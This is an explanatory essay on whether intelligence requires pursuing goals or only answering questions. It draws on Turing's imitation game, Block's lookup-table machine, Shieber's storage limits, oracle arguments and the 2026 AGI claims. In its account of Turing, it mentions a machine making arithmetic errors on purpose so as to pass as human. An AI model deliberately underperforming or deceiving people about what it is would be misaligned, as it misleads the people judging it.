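# Does intelligence require pursuing goals, or is answering questions enough?

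## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Intelligence has no agreed definition. The American Psychological Association's 1995 review noted that two dozen prominent theorists had recently given two dozen somewhat different definitions. Such definitions differ, among other things, on whether a system that only answers questions could be intelligent if its answers were good enough, or whether intelligence also requires pursuing goals, which means acting over time in a world where actions can fail.

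A hypothetical computer program can answer any question about running a small shop, such as how to price candles, how to word a job advertisement, or what to do about an employee who is always late. It does nothing between questions. A second program has to run the shop for a year.

Something close to the second program exists. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems on real work, took a three-year lease on a shop in the city, at $7,500 a month according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It gave its AI manager, Luna, a corporate card and $100,000, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The founders helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The shop opened in April 2026, so Luna has not yet run it for a year. In August, Stan's *An AI store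 manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna had picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It had also written an attendance policy, but lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit.

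Luna could answer the question as soon as somebody asked it, but for months the question never came up within the system. This is only one episode, and it may reflect how Andon Labs set up Luna's memory more than anything general about such systems. Still, it shows how a machine can be able to answer a question and yet not pursue it on its own.

In this report, the answering criterion is the view that giving good answers to any question is enough for intelligence. Its best-known test is Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. The goal criterion is the view that intelligence includes pursuing goals through action over time, so answering alone is not enough.

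### Models, agents and environments

Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. Usually they then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, the model produces some text and stops. To make it manage a shop, engineers place it in an agent loop, an ordinary program that reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it (such as sending an email or paying a supplier), adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The same model can therefore be part of a question-answering system, whose only output is a reply to a query, or part of a system that acts.

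Computer scientists usually describe acting in terms of an agent and its environment. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes an agent as an entity that observes its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. The environment is whatever receives those actions and sends back observations. For a self-driving car, it is the road network, including traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. Most environments of interest change even when the agent does nothing, and the agent's sensors detect only part of what is happening. In some definitions, the environment also returns a reward, a number that scores how well things are going.

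A policy is the rule that links observations to actions. If o stands for an observation and a for an action, the policy π takes the whole history so far and gives the next action:

aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

A thermostat's policy can be as simple as switching the heating on below 19 degrees. A question-answering system also has a policy, since a question is an observation and a reply is a kind of action, so having a policy doesn't distinguish the two programs in the shop. In this dispute, an agent is a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes they bring about. A system that answers "raise the price of candles" is an agent if it gives that answer because it will lead the owner to raise the price, but not if it gives it because it is correct.

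### From one answer to open-ended activity

Several kinds of behaviour fall between answering a question and running one's own affairs, and they can be ordered by how much the system has to supply for itself.

1. Answering one question. Somebody asks what an attendance policy should contain, and the system replies.
2. Holding a conversation. The replies have to fit with everything earlier in the exchange, but the other party still supplies each prompt and, for the most part, the direction.
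3. Finishing an assigned task of many steps. Somebody else names the end, such as a full shelf of candles. The system finds a supplier, places the order, notices that the delivery is short and orders again.
4. Keeping a goal through interruptions. The goal has to survive delays, other business and long stretches in which nobody mentions it. Luna's attendance policy did not.
5. Setting one's own goals. Luna commissioned a muralist, and nobody had told it to. But the mural served the assigned goal of a profitable shop. A self-set goal would be one that no instruction accounts for, as if the manager had taken an interest in local history and begun to collect old photographs of the street.
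6. Open-ended behaviour. New goals and new skills keep appearing, and there is no point at which the system has finished. Children at play are a common example.

The kinds are not ranked by difficulty. A single answer can be a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for decades, and many long errands are easy. A system can also reach the later kinds without passing through the earlier ones. A rat, for example, can keep pursuing food through many kinds of interruption without ever having answered a question.

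Writers who say that a machine needs "agency" or "autonomy" often mean different points on this range. Molina's intelligent systems take their tasks from a user, so they only need to finish assigned tasks. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes autonomy here to mean working without a human who directs every action, which leaves the goal to somebody else. The psychologist Howard Gardner required more of human intellectual competence. He said it had to include both solving problems and "the potential for finding or creating problems", which belongs with self-set goals. Two people may well agree about everything Luna does and still disagree about whether it has the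 agency that intelligence needs, because one means finishing assigned tasks and the other means pursuing goals that nobody assigned.

### Three claims about goals

The sentence "intelligence is about pursuing goals" can also express three different claims, and they need different arguments.

The identity claim is that being intelligent just is being good at reaching goals, so memory, reasoning and knowledge count only so far as they help with that. The necessity claim is weaker: nothing is intelligent unless it pursues goals, though intelligence may require other things as well. The evidence claim, which is weaker still, is that goal pursuit is the best sign of intelligence an observer can get, and it leaves open what intelligence is. The identity claim implies the necessity claim, and either one implies the goal criterion. The evidence claim doesn't imply that criterion, so a supporter of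 the answering criterion can accept it and regard a year in a shop as a very thorough way of finding out how good somebody's answers would be.

Many practical arguments for looking at goals support the evidence claim but nothing stronger. Molina, for instance, says an advantage of the goal-based view is that it lets us evaluate a system objectively from its outward behaviour, without dealing with poorly understood aspects of the human mind. Another argument is that a program that gives good advice about running a shop might have copied it from a handbook, but a program that manages the shop has to handle combinations of problems that no handbook covers, such as a particular supplier and a particular employee failing in the same week. If it copes, it has probably worked something out. These are sound reasons to test systems on goals, but they would be just as sound if intelligence were a separate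 capacity that helps in reaching goals.

Such an argument does not establish the identity claim, because the shop's profit also depends on its rent. If Andon Labs had found premises at half the price, the same manager making the same decisions might have turned a profit. The manager would then have been more successful but no more intelligent, so success and intelligence cannot be the same thing, even if success is a good sign of intelligence. A defender of the identity claim can reply that one shop is too small a sample and that intelligence is success across a great many environments, which is roughly how the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formally define it. That may be right, but it is a new argument about what intelligence is, and the usefulness of shops as tests does not support it.

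The necessity claim, that intelligence requires pursuing goals, has trouble with a shopkeeper who retires after forty years and from then on only answers her successor's questions. Her years of trade are far better evidence of her intelligence than any answer she gives now, but nobody would conclude that she stopped being intelligent when she stopped trading. A defender of the claim can reply that she could still run a shop, that she learned what she knows by running one, and that she has plenty of other goals. A careful version of the claim would therefore have to be about the capacity to pursue goals, or about how a mind came to have its knowledge, rather than about what it is doing now. There is a good case for testing people's intelligence on goals, but it doesn't establish either version.

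The claim that goals are "necessary" for intelligence can mean two things. It can be a claim about the word, that a thing without goals does not deserve to be called "intelligent", whatever it says. Or it can be a factual claim, that nobody could build or raise a thing that answers well unless it also pursued goals. Engineers could refute the factual claim by building a counterexample, but that would not settle the claim about the word, because the parties would still disagree about what to call the machine.

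### What the main definitions say

David Wechsler, the psychologist whose intelligence scales became standard clinical tests, defined intelligence as the global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment". Purposeful action is one of three parts of this definition, so it supports the necessity claim but not the identity claim. The first shop program, which never acts, would not meet this definition even if its thinking were faultless.

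John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This is closer to the identity claim, but the words "computational part" exclude money, muscle and luck, so the objection about the rent doesn't apply. It is not obvious whether McCarthy's definition would include a system that had all the computation needed to run a shop but no goal to use it for.

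Other definitions are based on the range of what a system knows and can reason about. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys described intelligence as the result of acquiring, storing, retrieving, combining and comparing information and skills, and using them in new contexts. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) describes two recent proposals for measuring AI in a similar way. Researchers at Google DeepMind list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system with a sample of human adults on each. A team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also uses ten domains, drawn from a model of human abilities that psychologists have tested extensively, and takes a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on this test. Such lists can include planning, but only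 as one ability among several, which fits the answering criterion but not the goal criterion, under which pursuing goals is what ties the other abilities together.

### The claims of September 2026

The question has become public because of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which usually means machine intelligence as broad as a human's. Some scholars had already said that AGI was here, including in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, and the heads of large companies joined them in September.

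OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he believed the model qualified as AGI. But when a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

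Huang had made the same announcement in March, that time in response to a specific test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said it could do so now, but added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, Kahn reports, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So he was willing to call a system generally intelligent for reaching a goal once, while denying that even 100,000 of them could do what he had done over 33 years. Few researchers accept Fridman's test, but Huang's two answers illustrate the difference between finishing a task and keeping a goal.

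People who agree that AGI has arrived disagree about why. Brockman argues from the tasks people assign to AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described a shift from chat to "agentic" uses, in which people hand over jobs such as booking tickets or a haircut. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that AGI came with the first large language models, years before Astra, because a system that has mastered language can attempt almost anything one asks of it. He calls the set of possible requests "open-ended", but the new requests come from the person asking, so a model could meet that description without ever setting a goal.

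Critics replied that the meaning of "AGI" had changed to suit the companies. Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus but says he changed definitions too, since he had helped write one definition of AGI and then argued from a list of ten harder tasks, several of them closer to superhuman ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch.

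The history of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not give either side much support. Mark Gubrud, who coined it in 1997, meant systems that could "acquire, manipulate, and reason with general knowledge" and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. The passage Kahn quotes from Gubrud does not mention goals. Ben Goertzel, who took up the term with Legg and others in the early 2000s, required both "autonomous self-control" and the ability to solve varied problems. A system that could answer any question but never acted on its own initiative would fit Gubrud's description much better than Goertzel's.

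## The machine that looks up every answer

The answering criterion is older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator sends questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to work out from their replies which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often as before.

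The players type their answers, partly so that their voices do not give them away. Turing's main reason was that typing draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may boast of their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask for a practical demonstration. If a machine explained perfectly how to run a shop, the interrogator could not ask it to open one.

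Turing thought the test lost little by being limited to typed questions, because they can cover almost any field of human activity. In his example, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate and, after a thirty-second pause, gets the sum wrong by 100. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would expose it. He claimed only that doing well in the test was enough, because a machine that thinks very differently from us might fail it.

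Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. He expected the computer to store about 10⁹ binary digits, half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It is hard to say whether today's chatbots have passed because, as *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) points out, there are only various Turing-like tests with different rules.

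### From passing a test to having a capacity

The verdict in Turing's game depends on the interrogator, and interrogators can be gullible. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

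The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tells this story to show that nobody should define thought by what a judge happens to believe. He therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. He also required the capacity to pass a test instead of an actual pass, because a system can pass by luck without having the capacity, and a paralysed person or a clever one who plays dumb can fail despite having it. On this revised view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". By intelligence, Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

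This is about the strongest version of the answering criterion anyone has given. Block then described a machine that meets it but has, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster".

### The table of conversations

The machine works by storage and matching.

1. Fix the length of the test, say an hour. A typist can produce only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
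2. List them all, and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible throughout. Block imagines a large and clever team with a very large grant, who might settle on the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give.
3. Store the list on tape.
4. When the judge types a remark, search the tape for conversations that begin with it, pick one at random and type out its second line.
5. When the judge types again, search for conversations that begin with those three lines, pick one and type out its fourth. Go on like this until the hour is up.

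Suppose the judge asks whether Aunt Bertha likes dogs and, forty minutes later, complains that she has contradicted herself. The tape holds a good reply to that complaint after that exact conversation. The machine finds the reply by comparing strings of characters, without working out that there was a contradiction. The programmers wrote every joke and apology in advance.

The tape would have to be very long. Suppose the judge can use 30 characters (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks) and types messages of 200 characters. The number of possible messages is 30²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹⁵. Most are gibberish, but the machine needs replies to those too, because a judge can type them. If the judge sends a second message, the tape needs about 10⁵⁹¹ entries. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block roughly estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, counting only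 sentences that make sense.

Block did not think these numbers mattered to his argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including cases nobody could build. He added that limits on how much information fits into a given space are a matter of physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole tape might fit inside a human head. People in that universe could think just as we do, and the machine would still only be matching strings.

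Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is too simple, relying on memory where a person would think. His argument doesn't depend on the machine being unlike us, since he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. He would also deny intelligence to a tape that came into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He admitted that he could not say much about what richer processing consists of, but he didn't think he had to, just as one can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

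### Whether compactness is part of intelligence

An obvious reply is that intelligence consists partly in producing many good answers with a small mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a version of this reply to Block in 1978. He would count the capacity to respond sensibly as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources it needs.

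In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block is logically right but asks how much this matters in practice. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science. In such a proof, a questioner becomes confident of a claim by asking questions that the other side cannot predict. Enough correct replies make the claim overwhelmingly likely to be true, though never logically certain. Shieber argues that a conversation can show in this way that a system has a general capacity for sensible replies and, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, that it is not a lookup table.

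Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a table could last. Speech at 200 words a minute, with about five bits of information in each word, carries roughly 16.7 bits a second. Each further bit doubles the number of conversations that the table has to cover, so a store of B bits runs out after t seconds, where

t = log₂ B / 16.7

Because of the logarithm, extra storage adds very little time. A store that filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a volume far smaller than any particle), could hold enough answers for a test of about 37 seconds. Making its radius ten times larger would add 0.6 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross a store the size of the universe, and if the replies have to arrive during the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic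 centimetre, would cover less than six seconds. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls a test of a few seconds "no Turing Test at all".

By the same formula, a table on a ten-terabyte disk would cover less than three seconds of conversation. So a language model that fits on such a disk and converses sensibly for an hour cannot be looking up whole conversations, though it may well have memorised many passages.

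Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further and makes compactness part of the definition. Let N be the number of independent outputs that a system can produce, where "independent" means that knowing one output is no help in predicting another. Let C be the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its stored data. Its intelligence density is

I = log N / C

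A table that stores a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and an intelligence density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A short multiplication program handles numbers of any length with the same few instructions, so its density grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi takes this to mean that the program knows multiplication.

The measure captures what is wrong with the table, but it has some odd results. A circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed length needs more components for longer numbers, so on Choi's account it computes sums without knowing addition, even where its answers match those of a program that does know addition. A few lines of code for long multiplication count as knowing something, though that is far from having thought or reason in Block's sense. Choi accepts a scale that runs from logic gates to brains, so these results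 are consistent with the account, but they suggest that compactness is at most one part of intelligence.

Block had already answered such proposals. Limiting storage restricts how the system produces its replies, so anyone who adds that limit is no longer judging by the replies alone. He also doubted that the limit would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer might simulate a particular person, particle by particle or neuron by neuron, and could go on for years without needing a rapidly growing table of replies. Block suggested that this computer arguably would not be thinking either. That example is much less convincing than the tape, and Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

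Block and Shieber agree on most of this. Block shows that good answers do not by themselves amount to intelligence, and Shieber shows that a minute of good answers is excellent evidence that a machine isn't looking them up in a table. Shieber's result matters more for judging a machine that somebody has actually built. The answering criterion can be made consistent with both results by narrowing it slightly, without adding any requirement about goals, so that good answers are enough if a mechanism of feasible size works them out.

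### The same table for actions

Block's machine answers everything and still is not intelligent, so answering is not enough. The machine also wants nothing and does nothing, but that does not make it evidence for the goal criterion, because a table can also produce the behaviour of something that wants and does things.

Suppose a robot runs a shop. At each step it receives one of ten observations, such as a full shelf, a short delivery or a late worker, and then performs an action. Over 100 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories of observations. For each of these, and for each shorter history, the programmers write down what a sensible shopkeeper would do next. The resulting table is a policy written out line by line. The histories don't need to include the robot's earlier actions, because the table already determines them. Once the shop opens, the robot looks up the observations so far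 and performs the listed action.

The robot chooses every action by matching strings of digits. If a delivery comes up short at step 12, the table's entry for that history is "reorder." If the supplier fails again at step 30, the entry for the longer history is "find another supplier." At step 80, after a long stretch of other business, the robot checks a worker's record against the attendance policy, which the AI shop manager Luna failed to do for months. Anyone watching would see the robot keep to an aim through interruptions and change its means when circumstances changed. The robot would also seem to learn, since the table can list one action for the first meeting with a dishonest supplier and another for the second. The programmers could even have it start collecting old photographs of the street at step 40 without instruction from anyone in the shop, which would look like a goal it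 had set itself.

The robot would need a far larger table if it had eyes. Block describes Martians whose eyes pass on pictures made of black and white dots. A picture with a thousand dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹, so a single glance has more possibilities than a 200-character message. The number is still finite, so the argument still holds. Block concludes that programmers could in principle use this method to give a robot every human behavioural capacity.

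*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But the programmers could add to the table any further behaviour a critic might request, over any fixed stretch of time. Block's case therefore counts against every purely behavioural criterion, including one that requires years of successful action.

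A defender of the goal criterion can reply that the robot only appears to pursue goals. It orders candles because an entry specifies that action, and only the programmers thought about outcomes, so it is not an agent. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the criterion from the robot's actions to how the robot produces them. A defender of the answering criterion can likewise require a system to give its answers because it has worked out that they are correct, a requirement the table of conversations fails just as clearly.

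Block's objection to his machine does not depend on its lack of goals. Suppose engineers replaced the tape with general methods for learning and solving problems, but left the machine without goals and idle between questions. The objection would no longer apply, since Block allows that a machine built on such methods could have an intelligence of its own. If they instead kept the tape and gave the machine arms, wheels and a shop to run, the objection would be as strong as before.

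One could still argue that working out an answer requires a goal, even if it is only the goal of finding that answer. That is a claim about reasoning, and it would need an argument that doesn't rely on the lookup table. Block's example also doesn't settle whether an oracle that reasons well but never acts would be intelligent.

### Tests that ask for more than conversation

Long before Block, some philosophers had complained that Turing's game requires too little. In a 1964 paper, Keith Gunderson imagined a game in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box of rocks with an electric eye, which drops a rock whenever a foot appears, might fool the interrogator as often as the man does, but we would conclude little from this about what rocks can do. Gunderson argued that thinking covers many abilities, and that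 success at one kind of performance is only one example of what a thinker can do.

This is only partly fair to Turing, because conversation takes a much wider range of abilities than stepping on toes. The interrogator can move from poetry to chess to arithmetic, and Weizenbaum's program would have failed at once. But a player does all of these things by typing. A more varied test could include finding the way home, calming a frightened child or noticing that a shelf is about to fall. It would defeat many simple tricks, but it would make no difference in principle to a machine that looks up its responses in a table, since a thousand new tasks would only require a thousand new sets of entries.

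Shieber reads Gunderson as saying that flexibility of behaviour is the hidden requirement for intelligence. The action table has this flexibility if it means doing many things well in changing conditions. If it means whatever in a person makes such behaviour possible, Gunderson's objection becomes a version of Block's.

Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a larger addition, called the Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must do everything people can do, with objects as well as words, so that nobody could tell it from a person by its behaviour. Turing had kept the body out of the test to avoid penalising machines for irrelevant failings, but Harnad put it back because he thought the meaning of words depends on it. A program that answers questions about candles might only be rearranging symbols that have no connection with candles, whereas a robot that can also find a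 candle, light it and keep it away from the curtains connects the word with the thing.

Harnad's test comes closest of these to the goal criterion, because pursuing goals is a large part of what people do. The action table could still pass it in principle, since Block's robot has every human behavioural capacity. Harnad held that no test of this kind can guarantee that something has a mind, and that we have nothing better to go on when we judge whether other people have minds.

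As evidence, though, the bodily test is stronger, and Shieber's formula gives an idea of how much. Conversation supplies about 17 bits a second, while an eye with a thousand dots that takes ten pictures a second supplies up to 10,000. Most of those bits are predictable, because each picture looks much like the last, but even if only one in a hundred is new, the universe-sized store that lasted 37 seconds in conversation would last about six. This adds little against Block's machine, which conversation already rules out within a minute. A day in the shop is more useful against shortcuts that need less storage than a table, such as memorised routines.

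## An oracle that answers every question and never acts

Block's look-up machine gives sensible replies without working any of them out. An oracle is a harder case for the goal criterion, because we can suppose it reasons as well as the best scientist alive. It answers questions accurately and does nothing else. If such an oracle would be intelligent, then intelligence doesn't require pursuing goals through action.

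Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think such an oracle would be intelligent. The four of them, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego, declared in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI was already here. They use the oracle to answer critics who say that language models lack agency. They agree that a language model forms no goals of its own and starts nothing unprompted, and that even a coding agent usually waits for a user to give it a task. But they reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy".

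### The argument in steps

Chen and colleagues did not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every field or resemble a human inside.
2. We judge whether other people have general intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
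3. A thing that never moves can be intelligent. People would credit intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it.
4. A thing that never starts anything can be intelligent. The example is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when somebody asks.
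5. Current language models answer well enough, in enough fields, to meet the standard.
6. So they have general intelligence, and waiting for a prompt does not disqualify them.

In an article for the university, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence for step 5. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which the authors don't require because very few people ever make them. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers. Another group at the same university found in March 2025 that, in conversation, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the real people to be human.

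All of this evidence consists of answers to questions set by others, such as olympiad organizers or an interrogator. It can establish general intelligence only if answering is enough, so the argument depends heavily on whether the oracle counts as intelligent.

Two critics reject the rule that we should judge machines as we judge people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says that where an answer came from is evidence. We can usually recognise real fruit in a grocery at a glance, but we would look harder if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we cannot explain people's clever behaviour without appealing to intelligence, but that we can explain language models' behaviour by the statistical prediction of text.

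Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four authors, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful", which at least begins to answer Vannacci. We can know that engineers trained a model to predict text without knowing what it now does to get a proof right. Both objections concern whether language models are oracles that reason. They don't affect the oracle itself, since we can simply suppose that it reasons.

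### What the examples support

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, wrote that he would have pressed a student for "significantly more detail and argument". He described a rival view that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Against that view, Chen and colleagues mostly just assert that the oracle is intelligent. They add that we shouldn't confuse intelligence with autonomy because the two happen to go together in humans, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner thinks neither remark does much to show that intelligence can exist without autonomy.

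Conner is right that this isn't a proof, but a proof may be the wrong thing to ask for. According to a passage quoted on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the authors compared actual and hypothetical cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", to find out where the concept applies, rather than stipulating a definition. On this method, verdicts on cases are data, and Conner's rival view is a hypothesis that has to fit them. He doesn't argue for his view at any length either. But people disagree about the verdict on the oracle, and the other cases do little to support it.

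The alien who reached us by radio had to get a transmitter and decide to talk. The brain in the vat presumably remembers its life and may badly want to get out. Conner points out that Hawking was an embodied person who acted autonomously, with technical help, for most of his adult life. He chose his own problems, wrote books and travelled the world to lecture. In fairness, the three cases were used only to show that intelligence doesn't need working limbs, and they serve that purpose well. But each involves an agent with its own aims, so we can't learn much from them about an oracle that has no aims.

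The Delphi example has a similar problem. An unnamed commenter on Leiter Reports objects that people believed the oracle had divine purposes and chose to be passive with visitors. Chen and colleagues avoid this by stipulating that they mean a system that answers when queried. But then readers can't rely on their intuitions about a priestess who speaks for Apollo, and have to consider the system on its own.

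A better argument for the same conclusion, that an oracle can be intelligent without initiative, is that initiative is easy to add. Suppose an oracle has explained why a disease spreads faster in some towns than in others, which no doctor had understood. Engineers then attach a timer that asks it every morning, "What most needs doing today?", and hire a clerk to carry out the reply. The combined system starts tasks without anybody prompting it. If the oracle had lacked only initiative to be intelligent, the timer would have made it intelligent, which is hard to believe. The oracle could also have suggested the timer's question, because it can answer any question, including which ones people should ask it. This answers a critic who says that the intelligence lay in thinking of the question.

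### "Almost all cognitive tasks"

Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. Story argued that controlling one's movements is a human cognitive ability, so the disembodied alien might be intelligent but would not have general intelligence by their definition.

Story's example was motor control. His objection is more serious when applied to planning, an extension he did not make. Organising a house move and seeing it through is a cognitive task, as is keeping a promise for six months or noticing that a project is failing. People do tasks like these all day, but the oracle never does any of them.

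The authors could reply that "almost" allows some exceptions. Johnson reports their comparison with an octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, while our inability to do so doesn't count against our intelligence. But seeing plans through is a very large exception, and humans can do it.

A stronger reply is that the house move can be broken into questions, such as what has to happen before the van comes, or what to do when it is two hours late. The oracle can answer each of these, provided that somebody asks and reports what has happened so far. On this view, it has the whole cognitive ability and lacks only prompts. This is convincing for planning, but less so for remembering and noticing, because whoever knows that it is time to ask has already done part of the task.

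The blog post *Turing cycles* suggests that human-level intelligence is a mix of intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. The house move fits this quite well, because the oracle has everything needed to make a good plan but lacks the ability to keep the plan in mind when other things need attention.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have redefined it as success on tests. They cite Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. "Always" is too strong, since Gubrud's original 1997 description was about general knowledge and reasoning. Even if every early user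 of the phrase had meant the same thing, that would not settle what intelligence requires.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors' most interesting evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same final ratings as people did. But where the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm verdicts even when the prompt signalled the uncertainty. This is a failing in the answers, and a better oracle would admit that it didn't know. Much of their case similarly suggests that current models answer less well than their test scores imply, which a supporter of the answering criterion can accept.

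### Three meanings of "does not act"

People who say an oracle does not act can mean three things. Chen and colleagues combine two of them when they say models neither form independent goals nor start anything unprompted.

| Meaning | Example | Can the system pursue an assigned goal? |
|---|---|---|
| It never acts | A sealed machine that prints answers | No, it can only advise somebody who does |
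| It acts only on request | A coding agent that is idle until a user gives it a task | Yes, until the task is finished |
| It sets no goals of its own | A shop manager that works all year on the owner's instructions | Yes, for as long as the owner likes |

How long a system that acts only on request must pursue a goal depends on the request. "Correct this line of code" takes seconds. "Run the shop for a year" is also a single request, but a system that carried it out would have to keep to its goal through many changes in circumstances. If the system couldn't return to a matter after its reply ended, someone would have to bring up the same employee's lateness again every week.

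Lacking self-set goals has no such effect. A manager who never sets her own goals can still be extremely good at achieving the goals others give her.

The imagined oracle fits all three descriptions. Anyone who accepts that it is intelligent must therefore give up all three as requirements, while someone who rejects it may be insisting on only one. Conner and the commenter on Leiter Reports require new or self-set goals, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues require competence in varied environments, which a system could have while following instructions.

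The Leiter Reports commenter argues that intelligence requires goals the system sets itself. We call a response intelligent only relative to a goal it serves, and if that goal belongs entirely to the user, as with a calculator, so does the intelligence. General intelligence also has to cope with new and open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task, so the system must decide what is worth doing.

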